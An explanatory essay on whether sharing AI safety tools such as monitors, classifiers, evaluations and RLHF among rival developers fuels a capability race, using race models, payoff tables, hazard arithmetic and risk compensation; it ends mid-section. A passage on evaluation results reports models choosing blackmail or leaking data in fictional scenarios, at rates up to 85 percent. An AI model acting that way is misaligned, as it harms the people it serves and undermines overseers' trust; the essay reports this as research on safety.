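# Does sharing safety tools among AI developers speed up the capability race?

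## What is shared, and what it would mean to provoke a race

The companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models compete for customers, researchers and technical leadership, but they also share some of their defensive safety tools. These are software, data or methods for finding, monitoring for or preventing harmful behaviour by an AI model. Many researchers think rivals should share such tools. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which holds that competitors can share much of what they learn about safety at "little to no competitive cost". Its example is the aircraft industry, where Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards.

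The opposing worry is that a tool that makes a dangerous technology safer also makes it easier to keep developing. If one developer shares a tool that lets a rival move faster, then hurries to stay ahead, sharing may have fed a capability race, in which each developer advances its models faster because its rivals do. The opposite of racing is pacing, which means advancing capabilities only as fast as safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing in September 2026. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, start from that call and from the familiar obstacle to it, that each firm expects a rival to keep going if it slows down.

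### Tools and ways of sharing them

Defensive safety tools differ in how close they come to the model itself. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Some evaluations are benchmarks, standardised sets of tasks that allow models' scores to be compared. In others, experts spend weeks trying to get dangerous help from a model. The results can determine whether a company may deploy a system that cost billions of dollars to build.

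A monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that reads a model's inputs, outputs or actions and flags harmful ones. Many monitors are classifiers, which sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. An input classifier checks a request before the main model answers it, an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it, and neither changes the main model.

Training methods change how the model itself behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people judge a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers they prefer.

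Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked which safety work rival states could do together without helping each other gain dangerous capabilities. They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on written protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI systems than on evaluations or shared infrastructure. They also thought that jointly testing monitoring systems carries less risk than jointly testing the models being monitored. This is somewhat reassuring about monitors, but it concerns what a rival could learn or copy from the work, and a tool can also change a rival's plans without teaching it anything.

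Who gets a safety tool depends on how its developer shares it. The developer can publish the tool for anyone to download, but can't take it back afterward. It can also give the tool to one other firm under agreed terms, or share it through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, where members benefit and outsiders may not. Open release may be most helpful to developers that are far behind, while a private exchange changes the position of one known rival.

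### The claim as a chain of causes

Take two invented developers, A and B. A has built a misuse monitor, a small model that reads conversations and stops those in which someone seeks help with a cyberattack. B has a strong model nearly ready, but its own filter is poor, and B plans to spend some months improving it before release. A gives B the monitor. The claim that the gift provokes a race then runs as follows:

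1. A shares the monitor.
2. B adopts it.
3. B's best choice changes. A faster schedule or a riskier model now serves B better than its old plan did.
4. A sees this, or expects it, and speeds up or takes more risk in turn.
5. The total risk of serious harm from both developers ends higher than it would have been without the gift.

Any step in this chain can fail. B may find that the monitor does not work with its model. B may install it and keep to the old schedule because a shortage of chips was already holding up the release. A may already have been going as fast as it could. And if both developers do speed up, the total risk may still fall, since the monitor also stops attacks. Sharing the monitor provoked a race if B hurried because of the monitor and A hurried because of B. Even then, A should have kept the monitor to itself only if the extra haste reduced safety by more than the monitor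 increased it.

The Singapore document's phrase "little to no competitive cost" describes what the giver loses. It does not settle whether sharing provokes a race, because B might change its plans even if A loses nothing by sharing.

### Speed, risk and the gap between rivals

People who argue about sharing safety tools often conflate three outcomes: faster development, higher total risk, and a change in the gap between the leading developer and its rivals. Any of these can happen without the others.

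To keep speed and risk apart it helps to have the notion of hazard, the rate per unit of time at which a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a convenient example: a hazard of 1 percent a month, kept up for a year, adds up to 0.12, which makes the probability of catastrophe about 11 percent. (The exact formula is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the monthly hazards. The result is a little below 12 percent because a disaster can strike only once.)

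Suppose that A and B would need 24 months to reach some milestone, with a 1 percent hazard of disaster each month. The probability of disaster before they reach it is about 21 percent. If they share the monitor, they get there in 18 months. If the monitor cuts the monthly hazard to 0.5 percent and haste pushes it back up to 0.8 percent, the total probability is about 13 percent, so development has become both faster and safer. If haste instead pushes the monthly hazard to 1.5 percent, the total is about 24 percent, and sharing has made disaster more likely. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why evidence that sharing speeds up development is not enough to show that it causes harm.

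Faster development can even lower risk by itself. Gan distinguishes two dangers. Having a model of a given capability in use adds risk every month, while training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, adds risk with each step up in capability. Delay prolongs exposure to the first danger, but it also gives safety research time to build knowledge that protects every later model. If all the danger comes from having models in use and stays constant from month to month, and safety knowledge depends only on the date, slower development adds risk.

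Gan does not think this is the likely case. In his illustrative calibration, three racing companies take 18 months to get through the most dangerous stretch of development, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A common rule on research effort would lengthen that period to 69 months and cut the probability to about 4 percent. Much of the difference comes from the safety yield, the protective knowledge that a month of safety research produces. Gan sets it so that a year of this research multiplies the later hazard by 0.36. The inputs come from a scenario and nobody has measured them, so the result shows how strong the link between speed and risk could be but is little evidence of its actual strength.

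The gap between rivals is a separate matter from how fast they develop AI. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguished openness that speeds up AI development from openness that makes the race closer, and worried much more about the second. Suppose a control method needs six months of work after the rest of a system is finished. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would have to let a less careful rival finish first. This problem can arise even if no one develops AI faster than before.

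Bostrom was mainly concerned with the sharing of science and code, and called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" so long as it does not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. The difficulty with sharing the monitor is meeting that condition. B may catch up even if it learns nothing about A's main model, because the engineers who were going to build B's filter can now work on something else.

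Researchers disagree about whether a closer race is always worse. In Gan's model, companies that immediately publish every capability finding slow down to the pace they would have agreed on, because no one can get ahead and each bears all the danger its own research adds. Real releases are late and incomplete, so sharing can bring rivals close enough to fear each other while still leaving each a chance to get ahead.

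### Best response and equilibrium

Whether B changes its plans depends on its other options and on what it expects A to do. A competitor's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what the others choose. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own.

The payoffs behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrate this well. Each of two developers plays Safe throughout or Unsafe throughout. Unsafe play is faster but carries some probability of a disaster that wipes out everything the unsafe developer has earned. The table gives one developer's average payoff at two values of that probability.

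| Own choice, rival's choice | Disaster probability 0.6 | Disaster probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, Safe | 49 | 73 |
| Safe, Unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | 27 | 41 |

At a disaster probability of 0.6, Safe is the best response to Safe (59 against 49) and Unsafe is the best response to Unsafe (27 against 5). There are therefore two equilibria, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects of the other. At 0.4, Unsafe gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so both play it and get 41 each, although each would get 59 if both played Safe. The safe equilibrium exists only above about 0.515, and above about 0.92 it is the only one.

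*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) identifies when the same kind of trap occurs in a model where developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. If cutting corners makes a developer one and a half times as fast and the final prize is near, the trap occurs when the probability of disaster is between 0.33 and 0.78. In that range, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would do better if all developed safely. Below 0.33, developers earn more by cutting corners, even as a group, while above 0.78 they choose to develop safely without being made to.

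### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Much of the later theory builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random with every value between 0 and some maximum µ equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is c − s, so taking precautions lowers it, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

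A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, a measure of how bad the team considers a rival's win. At e = 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means losing to another firm seems 40 percent as bad as catastrophe.

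Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time with no risk of disaster, so each has an expected utility of 0.5. If B lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which raises its expected utility by about 0.01. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs a 1 percent risk of disaster, which lowers its expected utility by 0.005. B therefore gains about 0.005 overall by reducing its safety.

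A larger cut helps B even more. B's best response is to drop to about 0.82, where it wins two times in three and expects 0.54, while A's expected result falls to 0.33. A's best response to 0.82 is about 0.70. B then drops to 0.62, A to 0.57, B to 0.54, and so on towards 0.5. At that level, another small cut gains exactly as much as it loses, because it makes a team more likely to win, but with an AI that works only half the time. The probability of disaster is now one half, and each team expects 0.25, half of what it expected when both were careful. Neither team wanted this outcome, and neither can fix it alone. Armstrong and colleagues call the process a ratchet.

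If n teams know nothing about capabilities, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en), capped at 1, where µ is the importance of skill and e is the enmity between teams. When µ and e are both 1, safety is 0.5 with two teams and 0.25 with four. With two teams, lowering enmity to 0.5 raises safety to 1. A larger µ also raises safety, because skill then decides the race and skimping on precautions gives a team little advantage.

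When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's choice of safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up, ∆. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the runner-up must lower its own to s − ∆, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. The two payoffs are equal when s = ∆/e, so this is the highest safety level at which the leader can keep the runner-up from trying to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses 0.5. Halving the lead lowers that choice to 0.25 and raises the probability of disaster from 50 to 75 percent, which illustrates Bostrom's point about closeness.

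The model's severe results depend largely on two assumptions, that the more capable competitor is certain to win and that only the winner can cause an accident. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager dispute both. They add a measure of decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in capability raises the chance of winning. In their model, when decisiveness is low, luck outweighs anything a team could gain by taking risks, and the race is perfectly safe. In support, they note that leading AI companies publish results about their capabilities and still invest in safety, which the original model would not predict.

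The model also leaves out how long development takes, a limit that matters for shared tools. Teams choose how much risk to run and one finishes first, but the model doesn't specify whether that takes two years or five. It can therefore explain why rivals cut precautions, but not show that they develop faster.

### How a shared tool would enter such a model

In the model, a team becomes safer by giving up some of its progress in the race. Adding a free, ready-made monitor to the model requires deciding which quantity the monitor changes, and there are at least four candidates.

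Sharing the monitor could add capability. If B trails A by 0.2 and the monitor saves B enough work to gain 0.1, A's lead is halved, which affects A's safety as just described. If B is the leader, the same gain widens its lead and lets it be more cautious. If both gain equally, the lead and the risk stay the same. Bucknall and colleagues similarly treat an advance of the whole frontier and an advance by one rival as separate dangers.

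A monitor could also lower the risk at a given capability, as its makers intend. This corresponds to moving from the left-hand column of the payoff table to the right-hand one. In that table, lowering the probability of disaster from 0.6 to 0.4 removes the equilibrium in which both developers act safely. Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because an activity has become safer. Lowering the probability from 0.9 to 0.6 would keep the safe equilibrium, so a tool's effect depends on how high the risk was before.

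A shared tool could also speed up safety progress itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose their speed while a safety threshold rises steadily. There is no hazard while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, and above it the hazard depends on how far above it that firm is. When the threshold rises faster, pacing is an equilibrium under a wider range of conditions and racing under a narrower one, so a tool that speeds up the threshold works against the race. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. The threshold in the model also rises independently of the two firms, as if outside research drove it, so the model fits a published method better than a tool A shares privately with B.

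Finally, a tool could reveal information about rivals. Evaluations are the most obvious example, since two firms that run the same test can compare scores, but a monitor can also be revealing, because the requests that A has trained it to block hint at what A's model can do. In the two-team case with µ = 1 and e = 1, the average probability of disaster is one half when nobody knows any capabilities and two thirds when everybody knows them all. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that revealing capabilities increases the danger only in highly decisive races, and that it is safer than hiding them in less decisive ones.

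## Safety tools that add capability or clear the way for a release

A shared safety tool can speed up a rival even if neither developer considers what the other is doing. In the example of developers A and B, A's monitor might improve B's product, or it might be the last thing B needed before it could release its model. Either way, B's model would reach users sooner.

Researchers call safety work dual-use when it also makes AI systems more capable. Some overlap is hard to avoid, because much safety research tries to make models do what people want, which makes them more useful almost by definition. Whether the same work also lets a model do harder tasks depends on the tool.

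### Training with human feedback

The best-known dual-use tool is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it to make its language model GPT-3 follow written instructions. People preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people preferred the retrained one 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when the original got a few worked examples first.

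A developer that adopted the method in 2022 could therefore please its users with a model less than a hundredth the size, a large gain in usefulness. The comparison does not show that the small model could solve harder problems, since the raters only judged which answer they liked better.

It is much less clear how much the method sped up AI development as a whole. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in November 2022. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an early 2023 essay by a researcher who helped develop the method, argued that it had little effect on AI companies' income, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. A commenter replied that ChatGPT owed most of its success to human feedback and had drawn around $10 billion of extra investment into AI capabilities.

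The two disagreed less than it first seemed. The commenter put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. The essay's author could accept that, and guessed that very powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The commenter thought the effect was larger, because this money went more directly into advanced AI than most investment does, and because ChatGPT might have changed the race itself.

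They still disagreed about what would have happened without human feedback. OpenAI had released one model that learned by imitating highly rated answers and then a successor trained with human feedback, but the successor may also have learned from different data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. The commenter also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which one outsider guessed had not had this training, and which the commenter considered unviable as a product. These are all guesses by well-informed people who had no measurements.

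Even if the effect was large, other researchers would probably have developed the method eventually. In that case, safety researchers only made the gain arrive sooner, along with whatever safety the method provided. A developer that received the method today would gain little, because all the leading companies already use some form of it. The case is more relevant to new training methods that only one company has.

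Alignment techniques make a system pursue the goals its operators intend. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some of these techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because malicious users could apply them to shape a system's behaviour in detail. It recommends that technical alignment papers routinely assess this risk.

### Evaluations as training targets

An evaluation doesn't improve a model by itself, but developers can train towards it. Bucknall and colleagues use the term "benchmark-chasing" to describe how a difficult test leads developers to put more effort into raising their scores. If a program marks the answers, developers can also train the model on the test by rewarding each correct answer.

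A test made for safety research can later be used to measure capability. The creators of GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, wanted it for experiments on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that GPQA scores rose and fell with general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used GPQA as one of two tests of how much models know.

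The methods that come with an evaluation may be more useful to a rival than the questions. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers need elicitation techniques, which bring out its best performance on a task. One such technique, telling a model to think step by step, improved results on many tasks, and Bucknall and colleagues note that some reasoning models now have the instruction built in. A recipient can use a technique like this without further research.

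Tests for dangerous abilities carry an additional risk because a developer that wanted a model with those abilities could use the scores to guide its training. A test of whether a model makes false or biased statements is much safer to share, and it would be good if rivals competed to do well on it. The evidence for all this consists of plausible mechanisms and a few examples, which aren't enough to estimate how many weeks a rival would save.

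### Interpretability

Interpretability research studies how a model's internal computations produce its answers, and understanding a mechanism may suggest a better design. In 2022, the designers of H3, an architecture that processes long texts with less computation, said that earlier interpretability work at Anthropic had inspired part of their design. This alarmed some safety researchers. Participants in the debate that followed knew of no leading model that had benefited from an advance of this kind. They also pointed out that few new designs of any sort succeed, so the lack of a success so far is weak evidence of how much a single one could matter.

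*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) is closer to something a developer could use. Companies make "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, by training a base model further. The researchers tried to reproduce the effect of that training in a base model. The base model wrote the text, while they chose each kind of reasoning step using what the thinking model had learned, and steered the base model towards it by adjusting its internal activity. This recovered part of the thinking model's advantage, but how much depended strongly on how the developer had trained the thinking model.

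The result suggests that base models already contain many of the mechanisms for reasoning, which might help a developer train that ability more cheaply. But the reconstruction relied on an existing thinking model, so it didn't give anyone a better model than they already had.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) used a monitoring tool to train a model. Developers use probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect unwanted behaviour while the model is running. The researchers instead used the probes' output as the reward in reinforcement learning, which taught the model to make fewer false statements and to correct those it made. This was an efficient alternative to having an outside judge check the answers.

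Customers also want models that make fewer things up, so this is a gain in capability as well as safety. B could make little direct use of A's probe, because a probe is fitted to the internals of one model, but the published method is available to everyone.

### Classifiers that refuse less often by mistake

Replacing a crude filter with a better classifier can improve a product, although it cannot make the main model more intelligent. Every filter blocks some harmless requests, and a customer who gets a refusal doesn't care whether the model couldn't help or a filter blocked the request.

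Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a new set of classifiers increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, it reported that an improved version refused only 0.05 percent of requests. For a service that receives ten million harmless requests a day, mistaken refusals would fall from 38,000 to 5,000. Such a classifier would noticeably improve the product of a rival with a poor filter.

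B could not count on getting the same improvement just by building a smarter model. Wang and colleagues tested how well 21 models could identify unsafe behaviour in R-Judge, a collection of 571 records of AI agents at work. One model recognised 97 percent of the harmless records as harmless, while another recognised only 4 percent. Models that scored higher on a standard knowledge test were more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.71) but hardly better at recognising harmless records (0.16).

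The usual score on this test also hides the problem. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models scored. A developer that chose a shared monitor by this score might end up with one that blocks nearly everything, which would make the developer's release less attractive to customers.

### How closely safety scores follow capability

If safety research often adds capability, we might expect more capable models to do better on safety tests. Ren and colleagues checked this for the models of 2024. They took 26 chat models' scores on a dozen capability tests and combined them into a single weighted capability score for each model, which captured about 71 percent of the difference between models. They then ranked the models by capability and compared that ranking with the ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100 percent means that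 the two rankings are the same, 0 that they are unrelated, and −100 that one is the reverse of the other.

| What the test measures (a higher score is safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 62.1% |
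| Matching confidence to actual accuracy | 20.1% |
| Resisting harmful requests disguised by human-written prompts | −31.4% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues use the term safetywashing for presenting a general capability improvement as progress on safety. Their results also depended on how they scored the tests. One common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for the method in the table.

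Broadly, scores on tests of what a model knows rose with general capability, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave did not. More recent studies fit this pattern. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents take harmful actions in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability with a leaderboard based on which answers people prefer. Ren and colleagues had counted the same leaderboard as an alignment test, which shows how blurred the boundary between alignment and capability tests is.

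Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge were better at completing ordinary tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they added newer models, for a total of 40. Knowledge was only weakly related to refusing harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.08 in the original group and 0.34 in the larger one.

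The newest figures come from *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which scores models' answers in scenarios about human rights. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 points but lowered the average score for avoiding harm by 0.09. Two similar steps between Google's Gemini models raised capability by about 0.6 points and harm avoidance by at most 0.11.

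Capability gains, then, bring little improvement in behaviour. That is a reason to do separate safety research, but it doesn't show whether adopting the results of that research adds capability, because all these studies compare different models. To learn what a shared tool does, a researcher would have to measure one model's safety and capability before and after adding the tool, as OpenAI did in part when it compared GPT-3 with its retrained version.

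Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, nevertheless uses such a correlation to measure how much safety funding ends up advancing capabilities. In this model, an intermediary helps AI companies cooperate, charges them a fee and spends it on safety research. If the correlation is ρ, a share 1 − ρ of the money speeds up safety research and the rest speeds up capabilities, so at a correlation of 0.8 only a fifth goes towards safety. Above a critical value of ρ, expanding the scheme no longer makes the race safer.

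The warning about leakage is reasonable, but a correlation between test scores doesn't measure what share of safety spending ends up advancing capabilities. More capable models may know more about ethics because they know more about everything, and in that case a project to teach models ethics need not make them better at programming. Leakage could also be high where the correlation is low. For example, a method that made AI agents more reliable might be very valuable commercially even if the most capable models had been no more reliable than others.

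### What rivals could share without giving away capability

Bucknall and colleagues focus on the content of the research, and consider the risks of leaked sensitive information and sabotage as well as gains in capability. Their reasons for favouring verification and written protocols concern rival states, but largely apply to companies too.

Verification confirms a claim that a developer has already made, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. When it is done well, the other side learns nothing else from it and gains no way to improve a model. But a mathematical check of a system's properties could reveal some that its own developers did not know about, and inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and security. Protocols carry even less risk, because they mostly record what all the participants already know.

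Shared infrastructure is harder to confine to safety. A software package that makes safety experiments easier may make other experiments easier too, although developers already have so many such packages that one more would probably add little. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish the software that runs evaluations from the evaluations themselves. Rivals can share the software without handing over elicitation techniques or a way to measure dangerous abilities.

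Their assessment rests on reasoning about each kind of work, not on measurements of what rivals gained from past cooperation. It also does not cover cases where a monitor gives B no new knowledge but allows it to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

### Safeguards as a condition of release

Several leading developers have published safety frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and describe what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, sets two thresholds. If a model has "High" capability in an area such as biology, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it deploys the model. If the capability is "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's framework defines critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety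 case, a reasoned argument that its safeguards make the risk acceptable. A governance body must approve the safety case before general release.

Anthropic's policy originally required stronger safeguards at each higher level of capability, and a pause if the company could not provide them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause, partly because pausing would achieve little if rivals went ahead, and adopted public safety goals and regular risk reports instead. OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A missing safeguard therefore may not delay a release, and borrowing one saves no time if the company would have released the model anyway.

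There are few documented cases of safeguards determining a release date. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stricter safeguards, including classifiers for weapons-related requests, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold that requires them. This shows that the company's safeguards policy affected the release, but not that it caused a delay. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to do more safety tests. It released the model about three weeks after the planned date. A ready-made evaluation, unlike a monitor, might have shortened that delay.

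The clearest case is from April 2026, when Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations doing defensive work, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic said it wanted to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before making models of this class generally available. If a rival had already shared a proven monitor for this kind of misuse, the general release could have come sooner.

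How much a borrowed safeguard speeds up a release depends on what else remains to be done. Suppose B needs four months to build a filter and, at the same time, three months to get enough chips to serve its customers. It can release the model after four months. With A's monitor, the filter takes only one month, but B still has to wait three months for the chips, so the release comes only one month earlier. If the chips take five months, the monitor doesn't speed up the release.

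A safeguard can also lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise never have released. Say developer B releases a model only if it estimates the chance of a serious accident at 2 percent or less. B estimates the chance at 4 percent with its own filter and 1.5 percent with developer A's monitor. If B could never have improved its filter enough to meet the limit, the monitor raises the risk to the public from nearly nothing to 1.5 percent. If B would have improved its filter enough to lower the chance to 2 percent in a few months, the monitor makes the release both earlier and safer.

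B's limit may well be too high for the public, because B would bear only part of the damage from an accident. A borrowed safeguard can therefore be harmful even if B keeps the same limit and feeling safer doesn't lead it to take more risk.

### The safety tax

The time and money that B saves are part of what researchers call the safety tax, which is the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer. Suppose B's model would earn $50 million a month for two years, or $1.2 billion in total. If B builds its own filter, it loses four months of income ($200 million), and running the filter costs 10 percent of income for the remaining 20 months ($100 million). The tax is $300 million, or 25 percent. With A's monitor, B loses one month of income ($50 million) and pays the same 10 percent for 23 months ($115 million), so the tax falls to $165 million, or about 14 percent.

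These figures are invented, but real safeguards also impose a tax. Anthropic's classifiers of early 2025 increased the computing power needed to run its model by about 24 percent, although the later version added far less. AI safety researchers often try to reduce this tax, because developers are more likely to use safeguards that cost them little. But B can spend what it saves on making its models more powerful.

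Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied a similar problem in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, which examines what happens to safety when computing power becomes cheaper. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer with better performance is more likely to win the race, and safety spending reduces the chance of a disaster.

The answer depends mainly on θ, a number for how much harder it gets to make a system safe as its performance rises. In the model, performance grows with the computing power used for it, raised to the power β. Safety, meaning the odds of avoiding a disaster, grows with its own share of computing power, raised to the power α, but is divided by performance raised to the power θ. If a developer doubles the computing power it uses for each, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ).

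If α and β are both 0.5, quadrupling the computing power doubles the result. With these values and a θ of 0.5, doubling all spending improves the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 19 percent. If θ is 2, the odds get about 29 percent worse, because the extra performance creates danger faster than the extra safety spending removes it. Jensen and colleagues found that, when developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes the race safer only if θ is less than α/β.

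Unlike cheap computing power, a shared monitor provides safety directly, so the result applies only to the engineers and money that the monitor frees for other work. If making stronger models safe is not much harder than making today's models safe, B can spend those resources on both capability and safety and end up safer. If it is much harder, B ends up safer only if the monitor's protection outweighs the danger from B's additional progress. Nobody has a good estimate of θ for the most advanced models.

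### If only careful developers adopt the tools

Some people worry about the opposite problem. They fear that new safety tools will slow down the developers who use them and leave the lead to those who don't. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers with more capable models make faster progress, because they attract more investment and can use their own models for research.
2. Careful developers progress more slowly than reckless ones, because safety checks take time and computing power.
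3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without regulation, careful developers adopt more of the new safety tools than reckless ones do.

If all four are true, each new tool puts careful developers a little further behind, and the gap then grows by itself. Eventually a reckless developer takes the lead. Safety research without regulation could therefore make a catastrophe more likely, even if every tool works as intended.

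Some evidence supports the premise about uneven adoption. After adjusting for models' knowledge, Wang and colleagues found that the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in how well models avoided blackmail and leaks, and for more than half of the variation in how well they resisted harmful requests. One Mistral model chose blackmail or leaking in 85 percent of the fictional decisions, while OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1 percent. *PropensityBench* similarly found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models most prone to harmful actions, while Claude Sonnet 4, which also ranked high in capability, was much less prone to them.

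This shows that safety is uneven, but not that tool adoption is the reason. Companies might use the same tools with different skill, or train their models on different data. The groups were also small, with only a few models from each company.

The same evidence counts against the premise that safety makes developers slow. If caution had slowed companies a lot, safer models should generally have been less capable, yet the correlations are close to zero or change from one test to another. Careful companies may have had other advantages that made up for the slowdown, and a slowdown that is small today could become large if future models need months of testing.

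More importantly, the argument applies only to tools that have a drawback for their users. Companies that care little about safety still adopted training with human feedback because it made their products better. They have the same reason to adopt a classifier that refuses fewer harmless requests. They are less likely to adopt a long series of tests that adds no capability and can only delay a release. The tools that spread most evenly are therefore often those that add capability.

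Sharing can also reduce the disadvantage that the argument describes. If B is careful, it will not release its model without a filter, and A's monitor cuts its safety tax from 25 percent to 14 percent. A reckless competitor that uses no filter has no safety tax either way, so the gap between them narrows. The argument is much stronger against developing new checks with a high safety tax than against sharing a lower-tax version of a check that careful developers already perform.

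Helping a careful developer may still not make the race safer. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a subsidy for one developer always improves safety if it is large enough, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can then be careful without losing the race. A modest subsidy for a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival often reduces safety, because the rival cuts corners to keep up. If the rival thinks safety is almost trivially easy, helping the careful developer is usually better, at least when only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of numbers and did not prove that they always hold.

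*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of this work, suggests attaching conditions to the help, such as giving cheaper computing power only to developers that pass a safety audit. A could similarly share its monitor on condition that B keeps to an agreed testing period before each release. That would not work for a tool that A has already published, and it would not affect a developer that never wanted the tool.

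## Why a safer technology can invite riskier use

A shared monitor can change B's plans even if it adds no capability and B's filter was not delaying the release. The monitor makes accidents less likely, so a bolder plan may now be worth the risk, an effect called risk compensation.

Suppose B can release either a standard model or a stronger one. The stronger model would earn an extra $30 million, and a serious accident would cost B $1 billion. With B's own filter, the chance of an accident is 2 percent for the standard model and 6 percent for the stronger one. The extra 4 percentage points cost B $40 million on average, more than the extra income, so B releases the standard model. A's monitor then halves both chances, to 1 and 3 percent. The extra risk now costs B only $20 million on average, so B releases the stronger model. The chance of an accident has risen from 2 to 3 percent, even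 though the monitor works as A promised.

If a better monitor had cut both chances by three quarters, B would still have chosen the stronger model, but the chance of an accident would have been 1.5 percent, lower than before A shared anything.

Risk compensation can cancel only part of the safety gain. If a device would cut a risk from 10 to 5 percent, but bolder behaviour raises it to 7 percent, users lose 40 percent of the gain. They lose all of it if the risk returns to 10 percent. The device makes things worse only if the risk rises above 10 percent, as in B's case.

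*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) distinguishes risk compensation from moral hazard, in which someone takes more risk because another party will bear the harm. Suppose B gets no monitor, but an insurer agrees to pay half of its losses from an accident. The stronger model's extra risk again costs B only $20 million, so B releases it. This time the chance of an accident is 6 percent, because insurance doesn't make either model safer. A monitor would offset some of the added risk from B's choice.

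### Two rivals and three levels of knowledge

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper whose public draft is still labeled "preliminary", models two states competing to be the first to use a powerful and dangerous technology, though according to the paper, technology companies face similar incentives.

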